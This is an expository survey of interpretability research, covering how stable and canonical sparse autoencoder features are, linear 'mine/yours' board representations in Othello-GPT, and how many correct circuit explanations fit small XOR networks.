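The researchers chose to give the DINOv2 dictionary 32,000 entries. Much of the research on how dictionary size affects the entries uses language models, which predict how a text continues. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a list of activations for each token at every layer. If dictionaries find a model's own features, dictionaries of different sizes, or from different random starts, should share many of them.

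### How a sparse autoencoder learns its entries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual equations. The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates a strength for each entry:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The weights W_enc contain one direction per entry, and the encoder measures how far x points along each. The numbers in b_enc raise or lower these measurements. The function σ then sets negative results to zero or, in the TopK version, sets everything to zero except the *k* largest. The decoder multiplies each entry by its strength and adds the results:

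x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and b_dec is a fixed list of numbers added to every reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. S is a penalty for using many entries, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK needs no penalty because it limits the number of active entries. The last term, which only some versions have, helps revive entries that have stopped activating, and α sets its weight. Researchers usually keep every entry at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the entries longer and their strengths smaller.

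The loss therefore rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries. It does not measure whether an entry matches a concept or whether the model uses that entry.

### Why "blue square" can replace "blue" and "square"

Leask and colleagues illustrate one consequence with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a model represents each coloured shape as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A blue square is then x = b + s, where b is the direction for blue and s is the direction for square. A dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. In the nine-entry dictionary, the entry for "blue square" would point along (b + s)/√2.

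| | Six basic entries | Nine combined entries |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square", each at strength 1 | "blue square" at strength √2 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Error if only one entry can be active | 1 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the second uses one active entry, "blue square", instead of two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second, even though the model itself adds colour and shape. A dictionary with only six entries can't have a separate one for each of the nine objects, so a larger dictionary can reflect how the model builds its activations less accurately than a smaller one.

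The combined entries work best when colour and shape always appear together in the data. If some inputs were blue but had no shape, the nine entries couldn't rebuild them exactly, because each one adds as much shape as colour.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides a category that a smaller one treats as a single entry, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a smaller dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text within base64. These three entries roughly subdivide the original one, so the broad category is easy to recover by combining them.

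*Absorption* is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with a general entry for "starts with the letter L" and a specific entry for the token "lion". If the direction for "lion" includes the direction for "starts with L", the general entry isn't needed for that token and stays inactive, so it covers words that start with L except "lion".

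*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports dictionary entries that seem to detect a first letter but fail to activate in a seemingly arbitrary set of cases. Someone who named such an entry from its strongest examples would probably miss these exceptions. These failures were more severe in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active entries. As with the "Elsewhere" entries in DINOv2, an odd gap in a category can come from the dictionary rather than the model.

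### Moving entries between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of entries *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry can be divided further). To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, doubling the size each time from 768 entries to 98,304.

Leask and colleagues then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If the smaller dictionary already has an entry for "blue", adding a second copy makes the reconstruction contain twice as much blue as it should, so the error rises. If it has no entry for blue, the new entry fills the gap and the error falls. They call entries of this second kind *novel*. To classify thousands of entries quickly, they counted an entry as overlapping if its direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to that of an entry in the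 smaller dictionary.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at rebuilding activations where that phrase occurred. The average error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so there was no sign that the list was complete at any size.

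Some overlapping entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which is what composition would produce. In the example above, "blue square" has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to both "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the entries of the first. This *meta-dictionary* had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each of 49,152 GPT-2 entries from about four of its own. An entry for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

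These results show that many entries share meaningful components. They are weaker evidence that the "Einstein" entry is only a combination of them. The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. Similar things may also have similar directions without the model building one from the other.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

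Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so matched directions can differ noticeably, though they are far closer than random directions would be in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

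In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of the dictionary's 32,768 entries were shared. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,072 entries were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no match in any of the other eight runs. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active entries, but it increased with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones.

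Many unshared entries still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of this entry predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1), but the entry's similarity to its closest available partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a full list of the features the model uses.

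Short training explains part of the disagreement between dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one dictionary type on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of entries matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% matched after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether entries will reappear in another dictionary.

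In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the entries that don't reappear in other dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2, and called an entry stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of entries were stable and 10% unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

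Their explanation is that several features can lie in a small region of activation space that a dictionary can divide in many ways. They made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread throughout the space and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The position of the plane varied much less between dictionaries than the directions they used within it.

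In GPT-2, the unstable entries also occupied a similar region in different runs. But this region was much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

In a control experiment, dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable entries. The stable entries in the trained model therefore depend on something it learned, which is a good reason not to dismiss stability as a quirk of the method.

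### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Two runs can have the same entries and still differ in which ones are active for a given input. Suppose an input contains a blue square and a red circle, and the model adds the directions for blue, square, red and circle. With the nine combined entries, "blue square" plus "red circle" rebuilds the activations exactly, but so does "blue circle" plus "red square".

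In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries have this problem. They therefore call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable only if independent runs, given unlimited data, would agree closely on the entries and their strengths, apart from order and sign. Their method allows negative strengths, discourages overlap between entries likely to be active together, and uses an encoder that works in several steps.

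On artificial data, this raised the overlap between the active entries in different runs from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. On Pythia-160M, the same method scored 0.38, slightly below TopK's 0.40. A simpler version that only allowed negative strengths reached 0.63. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full method's low score to the difficulty of training the multi-step encoder on real activations. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, aren't sums of a few directions.

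In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for each input's best strengths. Their method recovered the entries almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. On four real vision and language models, the average similarity between matched entries was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six other methods.

The new method also divided things differently from ReLU and TopK dictionaries. In CLIP, the image network trained on captions, its small dictionary had an entry for golden retrievers, while one four times as large had six related entries for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept almost the same broad retriever entry at both sizes. So two methods can each give fairly consistent results and still differ in whether they represent a retriever as one thing or as a collection of parts.

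### A theory of atomic features

The strongest recent case for a true set of features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate about the activations h(t) that a model computes for a text t:

h(t) = Az(t)

Here A contains M fixed directions of length 1, which they call *atoms*, and z(t) gives the strength of each atom. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any text. The atoms must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ > 0,

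‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

whenever v has at most 2K non-zero numbers. This prevents two different sets of K strengths from giving the same activations, as happened with the blue square and the red circle.

Peng and colleagues then ask whether a different dictionary, with *m* entries and at most *k* active, could rebuild every h(t) exactly and satisfy the same condition. They prove that it must contain the same atoms with the same strengths, apart from their order, in any of these cases:

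- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

In other words, no other dictionary can manage with fewer active entries, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

The theorem requires the inputs to be *rich*. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts that activate exactly those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. The coloured shapes fail this test because nothing is both red and blue and every strength is 1. That is why the nine combined entries can describe them with k = 1 although K = 2. Real features often exclude each other too. For example, a word can't start with both L and M. When K is 2 or more, no finite collection of texts can satisfy the condition exactly, so it is an idealisation.

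### What a dictionary that is too small should find

Nobody knows M, and real dictionaries are probably much smaller than it. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom outside the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or M.

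For example, suppose C is 4 and six atoms are active in 80%, 60%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of texts. With four entries, T(4) is 10% + 5% = 15%, so the principle guarantees every atom active in at least 4 × 15% = 60% of texts, which covers the first two. With five entries, T(5) is 5% and the threshold falls to 20%, so the principle guarantees the first three. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

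The guarantee can be weak. If an atom's share falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of *m*, though dictionaries in the researchers' simulations recovered far more. The principle also assumes that the dictionary comes close to the lowest possible loss, that the analyst has chosen the right K, and that no atom always appears with another. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who only sees a tree next to a pavement and could use one word for both.

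Another theorem covers atoms that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ab". The second atom is never active without the first, so their exact directions aren't unique. A large enough dictionary should still have entries that activate on the right texts, but a medium-sized one may combine the general atom with each specific one, leaving no entry that covers the whole category. On this account, splitting and absorption are temporary, and the general entry should return as the dictionary grows.

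### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared the texts that activated the entries instead of the directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

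They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the entries in one dictionary had a match in another. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was never above 15% and usually close to zero.

The entry for the letter "a", for example, splits and then returns. The table shows how often the best entry for "starts with a" was active for four longer prefixes.

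| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 entries, the dictionary had separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general entry often stayed inactive for those prefixes. The general entry recovered in the largest dictionary. However, the largest dictionaries could use 128 active entries per text, compared with 32 for the smallest. When the researchers allowed the small dictionaries as many as the large ones, the drop at middle sizes disappeared. Much of the splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on active entries, as with "blue square", rather than from dictionary size.

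A reproducible core of common entries with a less certain remainder would fit both these results and the disagreement between random starts. Seventy per cent of 4,096 entries is about 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 entries. A large dictionary could contain all of these and still share only 30% of its entries with another run. Peng and colleagues found that common entries were more likely to persist, and in GPT-2 the stable entries were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones.

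The postulate implies that common entries should persist, but their persistence doesn't establish that the core consists of atoms. Dictionaries trained with the same objective could also agree on common patterns because those patterns reduce the loss most, whether or not the activations are exact sums of atoms. The theory would be less plausible if common entries kept changing as dictionaries grew, but in these tests most of them didn't.

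The embedding models are also limited as evidence because an embedding is a model's final output, which no later layer uses. Even perfectly stable dictionary entries for embeddings therefore couldn't show what a model computes with. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations that language models pass from layer to layer, which feed into further computation.

### Stable entries and the model's own computation

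Showing that the same entry keeps reappearing is different from showing that the model computes with it. Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence on the second point. They replaced GPT-2's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, removed some of the entries, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Removing stable entries did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. (They used four times as many to allow for unstable entries being active less often.)

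GPT-2 therefore depends on the information in the stable entries. But removing "blue square" would damage predictions about blue squares whether the model used the combination or used colour and shape separately. Removing only the "square" direction would be more informative. The model should still be able to answer questions about colour if later layers read colour separately, but not if they respond only to the whole combination.

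Jedryszek and Crook tested whether more reproducible entries are also better for controlling a model in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). They added a penalty on large weights when training dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The proportion of live entries shared between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, although only 1,699 of 16,384 entries remained live. They then added an entry's direction to the activations as the model generated text, and a second language model judged whether the text had moved towards the expected concept.

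This succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the new dictionary, compared with 6.3% with the old one. However, the researchers tested only entries that had a usable description. All 300 entries sampled from the old dictionary had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the new dictionary did. If every attempt with the other 115 had failed, the new dictionary's success rate would have been 8%. The researchers think that much of the benefit came from having fewer entries, but they didn't compare their dictionary with an ordinary one of the same size.

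A model could also compute with something that no stable entry represents. If it represents the days of the week as a circle, different dictionaries might divide that circle in different places. No entry would then reappear reliably from one dictionary to the next, even though the model depended on the circle.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check its safety, for instance by confirming that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope seems to assume a single correct decomposition. It also goes well beyond the evidence, which shows that networks represent many things as directions. According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, such directions account for everything a network represents, and each has one simple meaning, so a long enough list would fully describe the network.

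One objection is that it's unclear what counts as simple. "Dog" could be a basic concept or a group made up of greyhounds, pugs and other breeds. Using a larger dictionary doesn't settle this, since a big enough one could have a separate entry for every training example. It would then reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining how the examples are related.

Some features may have no counterpart in the input, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. If a language model has such a feature, the examples of text that activate it might look unrelated, and its meaning would only become clear from how later layers use it. Even an ordinary dictionary entry can have a broader role than its strongest examples suggest. It might respond most to one kind of noun, yet help the model choose between "is" and "are" for many other nouns.

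Some of a network's knowledge may also have no separate representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program could always move its knights correctly because of many small routines, with no part that represents the rule for knight moves. A list of its features would then omit the rule even if every item were accurate.

This doesn't rule out atoms of the kind Peng and colleagues describe, because their theorem is about reconstructing activations, and an atom in their sense could represent a count as easily as a dog. But it does mean that finding every atom would not be enough to explain the model's computation.

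Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which one suits the task. *A is for Absorption* similarly suggests that splitting an entry for "starts with L" into separate entries for capital and small letters may be better for some purposes and worse for others. Ghosh and colleagues found that the amount of training data needed also depends on the purpose. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens were often about as good as those of the same size trained on 500 million at concentrating a known concept in a single entry, although far fewer entries reappear after so little training.

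A researcher's purpose can determine how finely to divide a category, but the model's activations still show whether an entry follows that category. Someone studying spelling can choose between one entry for the letter L and two, but in either case an entry that stays inactive for "lion" will give wrong results for that word.

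## An Othello model that tracks my discs and yours

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model ought to represent, so a dictionary of its activations is hard to check. Board games are easier to study because the rules determine the exact state of the board after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this advantage by training a small language model on Othello.

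Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can flip many times in a game.

The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and computes 512 activations per layer for each move. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares in order of play. The data contained no boards, colours or rules, and the model was trained only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with a particular one of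 the four opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

### Two sets of labels

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than the same probes on an untrained model. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained model. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

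Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same in a model they trained themselves, reported in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. The table compares their results with those of the original non-linear probes.

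| Layer | Non-linear probe, black or white (Li and colleagues) | Linear probe, black or white (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear probe, mine or yours (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 98.3% | 74.9% | 99.5% |
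| 8 | 95.4% | 74.9% | 99.5% |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right 47% + 53%/2 = 73.5% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) sets a tougher baseline, which uses only which player placed each disc and ignores later flips. For black and white, this baseline was 80% accurate and the linear probe 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so that probe must be reading the effects of flips from the model's activations.

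### Why a linear probe cannot read colour

A disc in a corner can never flip, because no line has squares on both sides of it. Suppose a black disc is in a corner. It is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one move later, when white is about to move, although nothing in the corner has changed.

Let *r* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *r* × *t*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

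| Corner disc | About to move | r | t | r × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The first two rows are consecutive positions in one game, and the last two are consecutive positions in another. If the activations contain *r* and *t*, a linear probe for colour can only add a score for *r* to a score for *t*, so it can't separate the first game from the second. A linear probe couldn't detect whether two patches belonged to the same car for the same reason.

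A non-linear probe can combine *r* and *t*. In the post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that the original probes did this.

The new labels suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". The model's attention also shows signs of this division. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly every attention head in layers 3 and 4 attended to the moves of only one player, either the one about to move or the opponent.

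### How Nanda found the labels

Nanda started by looking for interpretable units, not by trying different labels. He noticed that some were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. One unit in the sixth layer seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. In both cases D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", so a single rule covers them. If the next square along the diagonal past D1 is empty, this pattern makes it a legal move.

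Nanda then trained two probes to classify discs as black or white, one on odd moves and one on even moves. Each was almost perfectly accurate, and their directions were nearly opposite. A single probe for all moves had failed because the direction for "black" reverses at every turn.

### What a simple probe is evidence for

Probe simplicity matters because each unit in a later layer starts from a weighted sum of activations, so it can use a linearly encoded property directly. A property that needs a non-linear probe would take extra steps to extract. If "mine" is linearly encoded and "black" is not, later layers are more likely to use "mine".

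This reasoning also led to a correct prediction. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted before the result was known that the non-linear probe was computing colour from something linear. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

But whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The unit represents distance non-linearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Choosing labels also risks circularity, because a researcher who tries new labels after every failed probe will eventually find some that work, and could even define a label as whatever a given direction measures. "Mine" avoids this problem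 because anyone can determine it from the game without looking at the model.

### Changing a disc inside the model

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their non-linear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal prediction and each missing legal move as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

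Nanda and colleagues got a similar result just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02.

These experiments show that the model uses its representation of the board, but they don't show which labels are better. Edits made through the black-and-white probe worked about as well, because at any single move, turning a disc black is the same change as turning it into "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. The labels differ only across moves. Nanda's opposite probes imply that adding the same direction on two consecutive moves would make a disc "mine" both times, but black on one move and white on the next.

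Linear probes can also succeed where the model doesn't use the information. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the board representation worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probes were most accurate there. In a one-layer model, a linear probe could read most of the board, but editing the board representation did not change the moves as expected.

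The model probably doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often has the right set of moves at an earlier layer than it has a fully correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty.

### Units that follow rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues searched for more units like the one Nanda had noticed. For each unit, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the unit's activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units in the sixth layer.

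They tested the rules by choosing two patterns that would each make the same move legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the units whose rules matched the first pattern. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of positions where the first pattern made it legal, but in only 9% where the second did. The units therefore contribute to the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the model must contribute too.

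The trees received the state of each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", so they could not have discovered those labels. But the success of such short rules is further evidence that the labels suit the model's computation, because if the labels were "black" and "white" instead, each rule would need a second version for the other player's turn.

### The same squares, described differently

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert a board of black and white discs into one of "mine" and "yours", and back again. Without the turn, "mine" and "yours" carry less information, because a position gets the same description as the one with every colour reversed and the other player about to move, though those two positions have the same legal moves. The black/white and mine/yours descriptions also use the same 64 squares, each of which is empty or holds one of two kinds of disc. So the model's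 variables differ from the ones the researchers first tried, but they don't divide the board into different objects.

The researchers supplied the squares, since every probe had a separate output for each one. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure across those outputs. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and combines them to read the board. It was 99% accurate with 56,582 learned numbers, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. Most of that reduction comes from describing three states with two numbers, which separate probes could also do. A version with vectors for rows and columns instead of squares was about as accurate, and edits based on either version left almost no errors. These results don't show whether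 the model's basic units are squares or rows and columns.

A Sudoku model gives a clearer case of units that differ from the analyst's. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained the model on step-by-step solutions. Linear probes for the digit in each cell were at most about 80% accurate, while probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or 3 × 3 box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. Editing the directions found by this second set of probes changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases.

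The row, column and box facts are less detailed than the cell-by-cell description, so they don't merely restate it. Suppose row 1 begins with 1 and 2, and row 4 begins with 2 and 1. Swapping the 1s and 2s in those four cells changes the grid, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits. These facts still determine which digits can go in each empty cell, which is what the solver needs.

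Linear probes for the digits that could still go in each cell were also perfect, so probe accuracy alone would not have settled the question. The relationships between those probes' directions are better evidence. For a given digit, the directions for two cells had a similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared a row, column or box, 0.65 if they shared two of these, and nearly zero if they shared none. The first two figures are close to the 1/3 and 2/3 that would result if each cell's direction were the sum of three equal and unrelated parts, for its row, column and box.

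### Whether a method without labels would have found them

Dictionaries trained on Othello-GPT contain entries for "mine" and "yours", but the number depends on the type of dictionary. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types, each with 8,192 entries and roughly 220 active at a time. They labelled each entry with any fact about a square that the entry predicted with at least 95% precision, then used the active entries to rebuild the board. F1 scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. They also cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features.

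Those scores come from comparing the entries with the "mine" and "yours" labels, which earlier researchers had discovered. Suppose someone in 2022 had scored the best of these dictionaries with the labels "black" and "white" instead. An entry for "D1 is mine" would be active when D1 held a black disc on black's turn or a white disc on white's turn. Its precision for "D1 is black" would be about 50%, far below the cut-off, so the dictionary would seem to have missed the disc colours even though it contained the right directions.

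A method without labels could therefore have found the directions, but someone would still have had to work out what they stood for. An entry that switches on and off while the disc stays the same is a useful clue, much like the one Nanda noticed in single units. Training separate probes for odd and even moves would then reveal the reversal even if nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", but the researcher would first have to suspect that the turn mattered.

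## A small XOR network with many correct explanations

Editing the board inside Othello-GPT changed its predicted moves as expected, but a different explanation of the model might have predicted the same changes. A model of that size has far too many alternative explanations to check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list nearly all the candidate explanations and test each one.

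Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The candidate explanations are combinations of logic gates, including these four:

| Gate | True when |
|---|---|
| OR | at least one input is true |
| AND | both inputs are true |
| NAND | the inputs are not both true |
| NOR | neither input is true |

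XOR is true when OR and NAND are both true, but other combinations of gates also work. We can therefore know that a network computes XOR without knowing how. An explanation has to give an algorithm (the gates and how they connect) and a location (the neurons that compute each gate). Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in either.

### Two ways to search

One strategy is to find the location first. The researcher looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole network even without the rest. *Circuit error* is the share of inputs on which it fails to do so:

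circuit error = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} 1[S(x) = g(x)]

Here X is the set of inputs, S(x) is the circuit's output, g(x) is the whole network's output, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit has an error of 0 if it gets them all right and 1/4 if it gets one wrong.

The researcher then interprets the circuit one neuron at a time. For each neuron, they choose a cut-off that divides its activations into "true" and "false", and a gate that fits the result. This gives a *consistent mapping* if applying each neuron's gate to the labels of the neurons that feed into it always produces that neuron's own label.

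The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its gates. The test is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records a neuron's activation. They then run the network on another input, called the base, but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of all pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree:

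IIA = (1/n²) Σ_{b,s} 1[N(b, v ← v(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))]

Here n is the number of inputs, b is the base, s is the source, N is the network, A is the algorithm, v is the neuron and V is the gate it supposedly computes.

### One interchange by hand

A network simpler than the trained ones shows how this works. It has one hidden layer with three neurons, p, q and r. Both p and q are 1 if at least one input is true and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 minus the number of true inputs. The output is true if p + q + r is at least 2.

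| True inputs | p | q | r | p + q + r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | false |

Suppose the proposed algorithm is "OR and NAND", with OR at p and NAND at r. The base has one true input, the source has none, and we replace the base's value of OR with the source's. In the algorithm, OR changes from true to false and NAND stays true, so the output becomes false. In the network, p changes from 1 to 0, while q stays at 1 and r at 0. The sum falls from 2 to 1, so the network's output also becomes false.

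The network and the algorithm also agree on every other pair of inputs, and on every swap of r, so the IIA is 1 for both gates. But p and q are identical, so an explanation that puts OR at q also has an IIA of 1. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network represents each variable.

One of the trained XOR networks showed the same pattern. One neuron in its first hidden layer matched NAND, and each of the other two matched OR.

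### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their main example. On a second network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR that a network of that depth could compute under their assumptions.

| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | about 45,500 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms with a perfect IIA | 2 of 2 | 4 of 56 |
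| Ways to place those algorithms in the network | 159 | 12 |

Some of these explanations differ very little. In the second network, one successful algorithm combines OR with NAND, while another combines NOR with AND and reverses the answer. Each gate in one is the negation of a gate in the other, so each algorithm redescribes the other. The other two successful algorithms also differ only in which gates they negate.

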